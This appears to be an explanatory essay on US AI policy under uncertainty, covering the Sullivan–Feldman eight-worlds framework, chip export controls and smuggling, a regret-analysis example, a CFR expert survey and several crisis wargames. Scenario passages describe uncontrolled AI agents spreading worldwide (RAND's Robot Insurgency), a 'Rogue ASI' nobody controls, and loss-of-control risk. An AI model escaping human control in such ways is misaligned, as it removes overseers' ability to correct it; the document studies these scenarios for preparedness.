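A slowdown like Plan A is very valuable if superintelligence is close and much less so if it is decades away, but a government has to choose a policy before it knows which is true. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people cannot agree on how likely each future is, or even on what would cause it.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, proposes a way to make such choices. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the American government. They argue that confident advice about AI usually depends on hidden assumptions, and they want officials to state those assumptions and test each policy against the alternatives.

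### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions, each with two possible answers:

- **Does AI progress reach superintelligence?** If not, AI is "bounded and jagged". It may be superb at mathematics or coding but weak at judgement, and its progress stalls for a long period.
- **Is catching up hard?** It is easy if rivals can steal weights, distil models or train good ones on older chips. It is hard if frontier AI also depends on hardware, data and expertise that they cannot copy.
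- **Is China racing to the frontier?** If not, it concentrates on using AI widely and copies American advances later.

RAND sorted its scenarios partly by who gains from AGI, while Sullivan and Feldman sort theirs by the conditions American policy would have to fit.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What Washington should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, protect AI projects from theft and explore mutual restraint |
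| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect its lead, take more time over safety and give allies secure access |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while building defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push adoption at home and abroad |
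| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education, industry and safety |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI a central aim of foreign policy |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment and make allied systems the global standard |

The right policy in one world can be wasteful or harmful in another. Washington would keep its best models secret in World One, but in World Seven rivals would soon copy them anyway, so it might do better to publish safe versions and win users. Other measures are useful in almost every world, including generating more electricity, funding basic research and attracting skilled immigrants.

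### Where chip export controls help and where they backfire

The United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, while Sullivan was national security adviser, so he is partly judging his own government's policy. He and Feldman think the controls are most valuable in World One, where delaying China even briefly could decide who builds superintelligence first. They would tighten the rules at every stage of the chip supply chain, as far as officials could enforce them.

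The controls also slow China in World Five, but the delay is worth less there. Washington would have to avoid rules so strict that they kept American systems out of foreign markets.

In World Three, the value of controls on American chips depends on why catching up is easy. They are almost useless if China has developed competitive chips of its own, but they still delay China somewhat if it relies on distillation or stolen methods.

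The controls could backfire in World Seven. China would get around them by copying American technology, while the controls would make it harder for American companies to win customers abroad. Sullivan and Feldman expect this only in extreme cases.

They discuss chip controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. In the other four, the controls would mainly make it harder for China to run AI across its economy. That would preserve some American advantage, but it could also persuade Beijing to race.

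### How well the controls work

The controls have clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its strongest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, the estimates come to 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

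Limits on tools and parts explain much of this gap. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In 2025 it relied heavily on foreign components that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. As Chinese memory production grows, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then the weakness of each chip will matter more.

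Controls on finished chips leak far more. Indictments and press investigations alone point to almost 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Much smuggling probably goes undetected, so the paper's median estimate is 660,000, or three quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026.

One route ran through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner within weeks after the controls were tightened in 2023. It had no customers at the time and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,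 told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking Nvidia chips into China. He denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting them.

Trade statistics suggest that the smuggling continued in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that China's import records put the value of servers sent from Taiwan at 75 times the figure in Taiwan's export records. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first sends them. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

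Even so, smuggling has only slightly reduced America's lead in compute. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and smuggled chips added roughly another 3 per cent. The extra chips matter a lot to Chinese developers, but the United States still has many times more compute.

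US licensing decisions could add more to China's computing power than smuggling does. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse export licences for certain chips. Sales of a chip to China could now reach half the number sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. The chips included Nvidia's H200, which has the same raw processing power as the H100 but more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be over four times the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Sales started slowly because Chinese companies had to wait months before they could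 order the chips, and then could order them only for certain uses.

In November, Washington tightened the rules again. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and Chinese companies may no longer rent large numbers of chips they are not allowed to buy. McGuire points out that a loophole still lets Chinese firms in the United States buy AI chips without a licence.

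The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking more than Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models used the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the early rules (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts also credit greater efficiency for Chinese progress (Osmonbekov, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026). The controls also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. Chinese models are still only months behind with the controls in place, though nobody knows how far behind they would be without them.

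There is some evidence that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers win customers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But Beijing has its own reasons for wanting independence from American chips. When Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in many foreign markets, so the controls are unlikely to make American companies lose much of the world market soon.

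### From eight worlds to one policy

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each proposal makes sense there. Officials should then look for ways to prevent or limit disaster in the most dangerous worlds, especially World One, even if they think those worlds unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by preferring policies that work in several worlds, keeping the option to reverse them, and identifying policies that would do serious damage if the base case were wrong.

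The government should have a plan for each world that it could carry out immediately. Intelligence agencies would track how fast frontier AI improves, how quickly others copy it and how much China invests, and revise the odds of each world as the evidence changed. RAND's assumption-based planning uses signposts and hedging actions in much the same way.

Washington relaxed its chip rules in January and tightened them in November, so the rules are easy to reverse, but their effects are hard to undo. A government cannot recall chips that it has let a rival buy, and a foreign customer who has switched to Chinese systems may not switch back. Officials who are unsure whether they are in World One or World Seven have to weigh these two permanent losses against each other.

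### An illustration with three policies

The following illustration uses invented scores and only two worlds, one with superintelligence and one with bounded AI. The government can mobilise for the frontier, spread existing AI or do some of both. Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in the world that comes about.

| Policy | Score with superintelligence | Score with bounded AI | Largest regret |
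|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise for the frontier | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Spread existing AI | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Mixed policy | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If p is the chance of superintelligence, the expected scores are:

- **Mobilise:** 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p
- **Spread:** 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p
- **Mixed:** 7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p

The mixed policy has the highest expected score if p is between 2/7, or about 29 per cent, and 50 per cent. Below that range spreading AI scores higher, and above it mobilising does. A government that refuses to estimate p can instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. This is also the mixed policy, which never scores more than 3 points below the best choice.

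Forecasters disagree enough to support any of the three policies. Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which would favour spreading AI if p were 20 per cent. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and a p in that range would favour the mixed policy or mobilising. Neither forecast is exactly an estimate of p, because they concern different events and earlier dates than a ten-year plan would use.

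The best choice depends on the scores as much as on the probabilities. Suppose the mixed policy scores only 5 and 3, because it funds too small a frontier programme and too little adoption. Then one of the other two policies has a higher expected score whatever the value of p. A mixed policy is worth choosing only if its frontier programme and its adoption effort are each large enough to work.

The risk of losing control can also reverse the result. Suppose mobilising in the superintelligence world has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 10 and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster scoring −20. Its average score there falls from 10 to 4. If the mixed policy avoids that danger, it is now better than mobilising at every value of p. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that, if superintelligence comes within reach, a later version of their framework could include the question of whether it is beneficial or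 dangerous, but a government deciding whether to mobilise needs an answer before then.

The same numbers show the value of early warning. With the original scores and p at 40 per cent, the mixed policy has an expected score of 5.2. A government that knew which world it was in before choosing a policy would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. If it began with the mixed policy, switched once it knew, and lost 1 point by starting late, it would expect 6.6. Watching for signals is therefore valuable only if the government can change policy quickly. It would gain little from a warning six months before superintelligence if new power stations and data centres took three years to build.

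### Where the three questions stand in late 2026

The case for expecting superintelligence has become stronger since January. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier AI companies think it could arrive within three to five years if larger models trained with more data and compute keep improving predictably. The November 2026 forecasts moved in the same direction, partly because AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Progress could still stall, but a government would now be unwise to treat superintelligence as a remote possibility.

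How far China has caught up in AI depends on the task. In July, Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building websites and other interfaces, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that it had almost erased America's lead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, found that K3 was far worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. An earlier American government evaluation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

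Catching up also seems to have become harder since the summer. Ahmed says export controls and a crackdown on distillation are among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A rival can therefore still copy ordinary commercial abilities fairly quickly, but has more trouble with some of the abilities that matter most to intelligence agencies.

China seems to want both wide adoption of AI, which Chan stresses, and frontier models, but its chip shortage makes it hard to tell how much each matters to it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. A government would build modest data centres if it did not want to race, or if it did but could not get enough chips. American chip controls therefore obscure one of the signals that Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence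 agencies to watch. The way China divides its scarce chips between training frontier models and serving customers would be more informative.

A reasonable base case is that catching up is moderately hard and that China is racing at least in part. That points to World One or World Five, depending on whether superintelligence arrives. The case for a new Manhattan Project depends on which of the two it is, but the case for keeping chip controls does not, because they help in both.

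### Limits of the method

The answers to the three questions affect one another. If each answer had a 50 per cent chance and none affected the others, World One would have a 12.5 per cent chance. But suppose that superintelligence, if it comes, has a 70 per cent chance of being hard to copy, and that if it is hard to copy, there is an 80 per cent chance that fear of being left behind would make China race. The chance of World One is then 28 per cent (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8). Officials who considered each question separately would put too little effort into preparing for the most dangerous world.

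American policy can also change which world the United States faces. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tighter controls make catching up harder, and that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first, turning World Two into World One. An American crash programme might have the same effect much sooner, if Beijing noticed it. Officials therefore need to estimate which world each policy would lead to, as well as how it would perform in the one they start from.

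The probabilities would be guesses, and officials have reasons to make guesses that favour the policies they want. An agency that wants a larger frontier programme can raise its estimate of the chance of superintelligence from 45 to 55 per cent, which is enough to change the best policy in the illustration. Choosing by regret requires no probabilities, but it still requires scores, which officials can bias just as easily. One safeguard is to write down the estimates before anyone proposes a policy, then publish the range of probabilities over which the recommendation holds. A policy that is best anywhere between 29 and 50 per cent deserves more trust than one that is best only at an exact figure.

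Sullivan and Feldman define success as security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values for the United States and its allies, along with lasting advantages over China. These aims can conflict. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) distinguishes military victory, which favours keeping the best AI at home, from economic victory, which favours selling it widely. Two American officials could agree on how likely each future is and still disagree about chip controls because one wants military victory and the other wants economic victory.

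Other countries would rate the worlds differently. World Two suits the United States because no rival is close, but Sullivan and Feldman expect it to make many governments uneasy. World Eight, where cheap copies of every advance are available, might be the best outcome for a country that buys all its AI.

Such countries also bear some of the costs of American policy. According to Nanos and colleagues, after the November rule Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule covers, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. A data centre owner in Malaysia with no Chinese customers could lose a year's business. A policymaker who counts only American interests would care about that loss only if it drove Malaysia to buy from China.

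## What expert surveys and crisis exercises show

A government that has to guess how likely each future is can survey experts or watch what people choose in a simulated crisis. Both methods are good at showing where informed people disagree, but they are much weaker evidence of what a real government would do.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts about the world of 2035. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents used sliders numbered 0 to 100 to predict how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, from two or three up to dozens, and how well countries would coordinate their rules, from common rules with enforcement to a separate system in each major country. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal,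 analyses the answers.

More than 80 per cent of respondents expected weak coordination on rules, and the median answer was 29 on a scale where 100 meant full coordination. They were more divided about how many actors would have frontier capabilities. Dozens of states and other actors would have them according to 54 per cent of respondents, while 46 per cent expected only two or three. Only 10 per cent answered this question between 40 and 60, so the average answer would describe an outcome that few respondents expected.

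If more than 80 per cent expect weak rules, at least 34 per cent must expect both weak rules and many builders, which is close to RAND's Wild Frontier. At least 26 per cent must expect weak rules and only two or three builders. A government preparing for many builders would work on defences against many users of AI, while one preparing for two or three would worry more about its dealings with those companies and their governments.

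Brandt and Segal suggest two reasons for the split. Respondents may disagree about whether larger models trained with more compute will keep getting better, which would price most developers out. They may also define spreading differently. Only a handful of developers have the very best models today, but many more have models that are a year behind. Respondents who differ on which models to count could give opposite answers even if they expect the same situation in 2035.

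The survey also asked which events would change the outcome.

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on coordination of rules |
|---|---|---|
| A government nationalises a frontier AI company | Over 60% expect fewer builders | |
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect fewer builders | Over 70% expect more |
| Major open release of a frontier model | Over 65% expect more builders | |
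| Poorer countries pool their compute | Over 65% expect more builders | |
| Conflict between the US and China | 53% expect fewer builders | 53% expect less |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect fewer builders | Over 70% expect more |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect | 44% expect more, 35% little effect |

A serious accident is the only event in the table that most respondents expected both to reduce the number of builders and to improve coordination, much as in The Corked Bottle. Respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely way to get a binding treaty, so a conflict between the two countries would also remove the best route to common rules.

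Something close to one of these events happened in July, a month after the survey closed, when Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3. Yet by December Chinese models had fallen further behind. A single open release may do little to spread frontier AI unless others keep following it. Most respondents had probably also answered before 12 June, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

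Other answers are more relevant to national power. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents thought frontier AI companies would gain more political leverage than any other kind of non-state actor. Just over half expected the economic gains to go to a few people in the most developed economies, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. A government cannot use these results to predict whether the United States or China will be ahead in 2035, because the two main questions were about how many actors could build frontier AI and how well countries would coordinate.

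### Who answered the survey

The council recruited respondents by email from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84 per cent were in North America, 5 per cent in Europe and 3 per cent, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Brandt and Segal say that the survey records what experts expect and that its sample is not representative. The survey is fair evidence of what the American foreign policy establishment expects, but almost none of what people in Beijing or Delhi expect.

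On a five-point scale, 73 per cent of respondents also gave themselves one of the top two scores for knowledge of international relations, but only 39 per cent did for technical developments in AI. Their agreement that governments will coordinate poorly therefore deserves more weight than their views on how many actors will be able to build frontier models.

Age made a large difference to the technical question:

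| Age | Respondents | Expect only two or three builders |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

Among people who gave their age, most expected AI to spread widely, but without the oldest group, about 57 per cent would expect concentration. Even in a random sample of 362 people, the margin of error would be about five points, so a 54–46 split would be hard to tell from an even one. The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Age might reflect something else, such as how closely people work with AI, or whether they remember earlier technologies that began with a few owners and then spread.

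### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants say what they would do rather than what they expect to happen. RAND first used the format to study nuclear proliferation, then adapted it to attacks on information systems, as *Strategic Information Warfare* describes. In the AGI version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's. The group hears a briefing and agrees on advice for the president, then does the same after a second briefing, which usually brings worse news.

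RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that the organisation has run hundreds of these simulations. Its reports on three scenarios cover 20 runs.

| Exercise | Runs | First briefing | Second briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A huge cyberattack, by an unknown attacker, kills 26 people in Los Angeles | Uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading worldwide |

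In the third, Viral Uplift, an AI-designed virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

In Two Moonshots, many participants wanted more investment in American AI and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how far to go, which Predd and colleagues attribute to a few beliefs. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its programme or speed up America's. Others worried more about the danger to humanity and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

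Both briefings in that exercise rest on technical claims that officials would struggle to check. The Chinese programme would cost about 16 times as much as all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025, and money alone would not overcome the chip shortage. The American company's claim would be hard to judge because even METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic had sped up. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, which would be useful whichever participants were right about first-mover advantage.

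*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials and 33 of them analysts. The groups disagreed mainly about who was to blame for the attack in the scenario. If China was behind it, participants saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

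Assuming that the most likely culprit is responsible could lead to the wrong policy here. Suppose officials put the chance of a Chinese attack at 40 per cent, a rogue AI at 35 per cent and terrorists at 25 per cent. China is the main suspect, but there is a 60 per cent chance that it is not responsible and that the United States needs its cooperation. Participants therefore looked for measures that would help in every case, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They doubted that the government could carry out a large, selective shutdown, because it did not know which systems were most at risk and would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign.

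Viral Uplift is the largest of the three, with ten runs and 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely. Officials can concentrate on known groups if AI mainly helps people who already have laboratories and training, but restricting the models matters more if AI lets novices make a dangerous virus, although restrictions would somewhat hinder science and business. Participants also disagreed about what should trigger retaliation. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any outbreak, whoever caused it.

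European players had similar problems and less control over the technology. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes international negotiations that moved too slowly for the crisis and governments that had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. One remedy was to use public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information. That would be harder for a small country whose contracts matter little to an American company.

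Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, says its aim is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's note-takers accordingly look for capabilities and plans that participants lack, so each report predictably recommends more of both. The specific gaps are more informative than these general recommendations. One example is the lack of a list of infrastructure to disconnect first.

The exercises provide much less evidence about China. Every participant plays an American official, and RAND writes the second briefing in advance, so the group's first decision cannot provoke a Chinese response. If a group threatens Beijing in the first hour, it never finds out whether the threat would have worked.

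### Intelligence Rising

A game with rival teams can test how competitors respond to one another. In Intelligence Rising, separate teams play the United States, China and at least two technology companies as they compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and divide up their research effort without seeing one another's choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

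Most games turned into a contest between an American bloc and a Chinese one. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI, as Amadori and colleagues predict. In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute and seized the island's chip factories. Losing the chips slowed American companies but did not stop them.

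The facilitators found that cooperation between states and a pause to check safety before the last step both helped, but were difficult to achieve. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, yet no team ever delayed its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator almost always offered that choice.

The game's rules probably produced some of the other patterns.

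| What recurred | What may have encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Teams stole AI secrets or model weights | Each team has a score for "cyber power" and can act in secret |
| American elections upset long-term plans and agreements | The rules hold an election every two turns |
| Washington found it harder than Beijing to nationalise companies | Facilitators made American attempts pass extra tests |
| Someone usually cheated on agreements to slow down | Facilitators could privately ask each team whether it wanted to cheat |
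| Governments reacted too late | The designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early |

These rules may be realistic, but if a designer assumes that American elections are disruptive, 43 games in which they are disruptive add little evidence that the assumption is true. A session also lasts only a few hours, so a team near the end has less to lose by breaking an agreement than a government that will still need allies next year.

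Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own influence. Three of them helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and then wrote the study, largely from memory. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared notes over the years they ran the games, so their impressions are not independent. The game is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and five sessions took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community already very concerned about those risks. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

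The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly to surprise players. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to those forecasts.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading actors. That gives 30 possible futures for 2030, of which they chose five:

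- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but its use spreads.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI keeps advancing quickly and stays just short of AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors control superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor controls it.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody does. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence within five years, because the organisers preferred extreme futures that governments neglect. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they thought it highly unlikely that soon, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The workshop's emphasis on catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of how likely participants thought it was.

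Fear of a first strike came up repeatedly. The group that imagined American control of the only superintelligence named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, since a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. Its members also thought a war could start merely because a country was believed to have superintelligence. Another group compared two rival state programmes to the Cold War and worried that each side would misjudge the other's strength. Looking back over the day, one participant said the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence.

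Participants judged the same technology differently depending on who owned it. The group discussing American control debated possible benefits and expected that other countries could buy access, though not to the most powerful uses. The group discussing Chinese control found no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They counted the United States as an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some could only suggest "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI". Little more than a year later, Washington cut off Canada's access to Fable 5, along with everyone else's.

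Players of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, usually portrayed China's government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. The facilitators gradually became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected Western states' independence. Yet 28 of the 43 games took place in Britain or the United States, and none of the in-person games was in China. Both groups were largely Western and reached nearly opposite conclusions, so neither is a good guide to how the Chinese government would behave.

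Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" policies, which help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They want governments to start on both immediately, because a bet may take too long to prepare once its future arrives. This makes sense for emergency plans and talks with rivals, but some of the bets conflict. For the AI Stall future, they propose removing regulations that slow AI adoption. For the Precarious Precipice future, they propose international limits, if needed, on how much of society to automate. A government could draft both policies in advance but could not fully carry out both.

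### How much weight this evidence deserves

A game can show that something is possible. If experienced officials playing the trailing side decide to attack, it is hard to argue that no sensible person would. How often something happens in games is much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in reality. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had offered a real and independent choice to delay dangerous AI, and nobody had taken it, statisticians would put the chance of a delay below about 7 per cent. But the games shared one set of rules and three facilitators, and nobody's life or career depended on the result, so they provide far less evidence than 43 separate trials would.

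Events in 2026 have so far matched the exercises only in part. Companies in the exercises never slowed down, but Anthropic delayed training by six weeks, although postponing the start of training is a smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished system. Chinese teams in the game acted almost as one, while China's real developers still compete with one another. Washington took only three days to restrict Fable 5, so it can react quickly, though it still acted after the release. The exercises were more accurate about how governments get information, since the US government depended on two companies to tell it about December's cryptographic weaknesses.

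Agreement between games and written scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises, and the CIGI report cites *AI 2027*, Amadori and colleagues' paper, and Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for mutual sabotage. Their shared warning that a trailing power might strike first is therefore partly repetition. The council's survey is more independent of this literature, but nobody can score its main forecasts until 2035. Repeating it every year with the same people would at least show whether events such as the June cut-off change their minds in the way they predicted.

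In RAND's Two Moonshots, belief in a lasting first-mover advantage was associated with support for aggressive action, but people who already favoured a hard line may have adopted that belief because it suited them. In a future exercise, RAND could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that intelligence agencies expect the first AGI to bring a lasting advantage, and telling the other half that followers would catch up within months. If the first half gave much more aggressive advice, the belief would be part of the cause, and better intelligence about how quickly rivals can catch up might prevent a dangerous decision. Running the same experiment with former Chinese officials would be harder to arrange, but it would fill the largest gap in the evidence.
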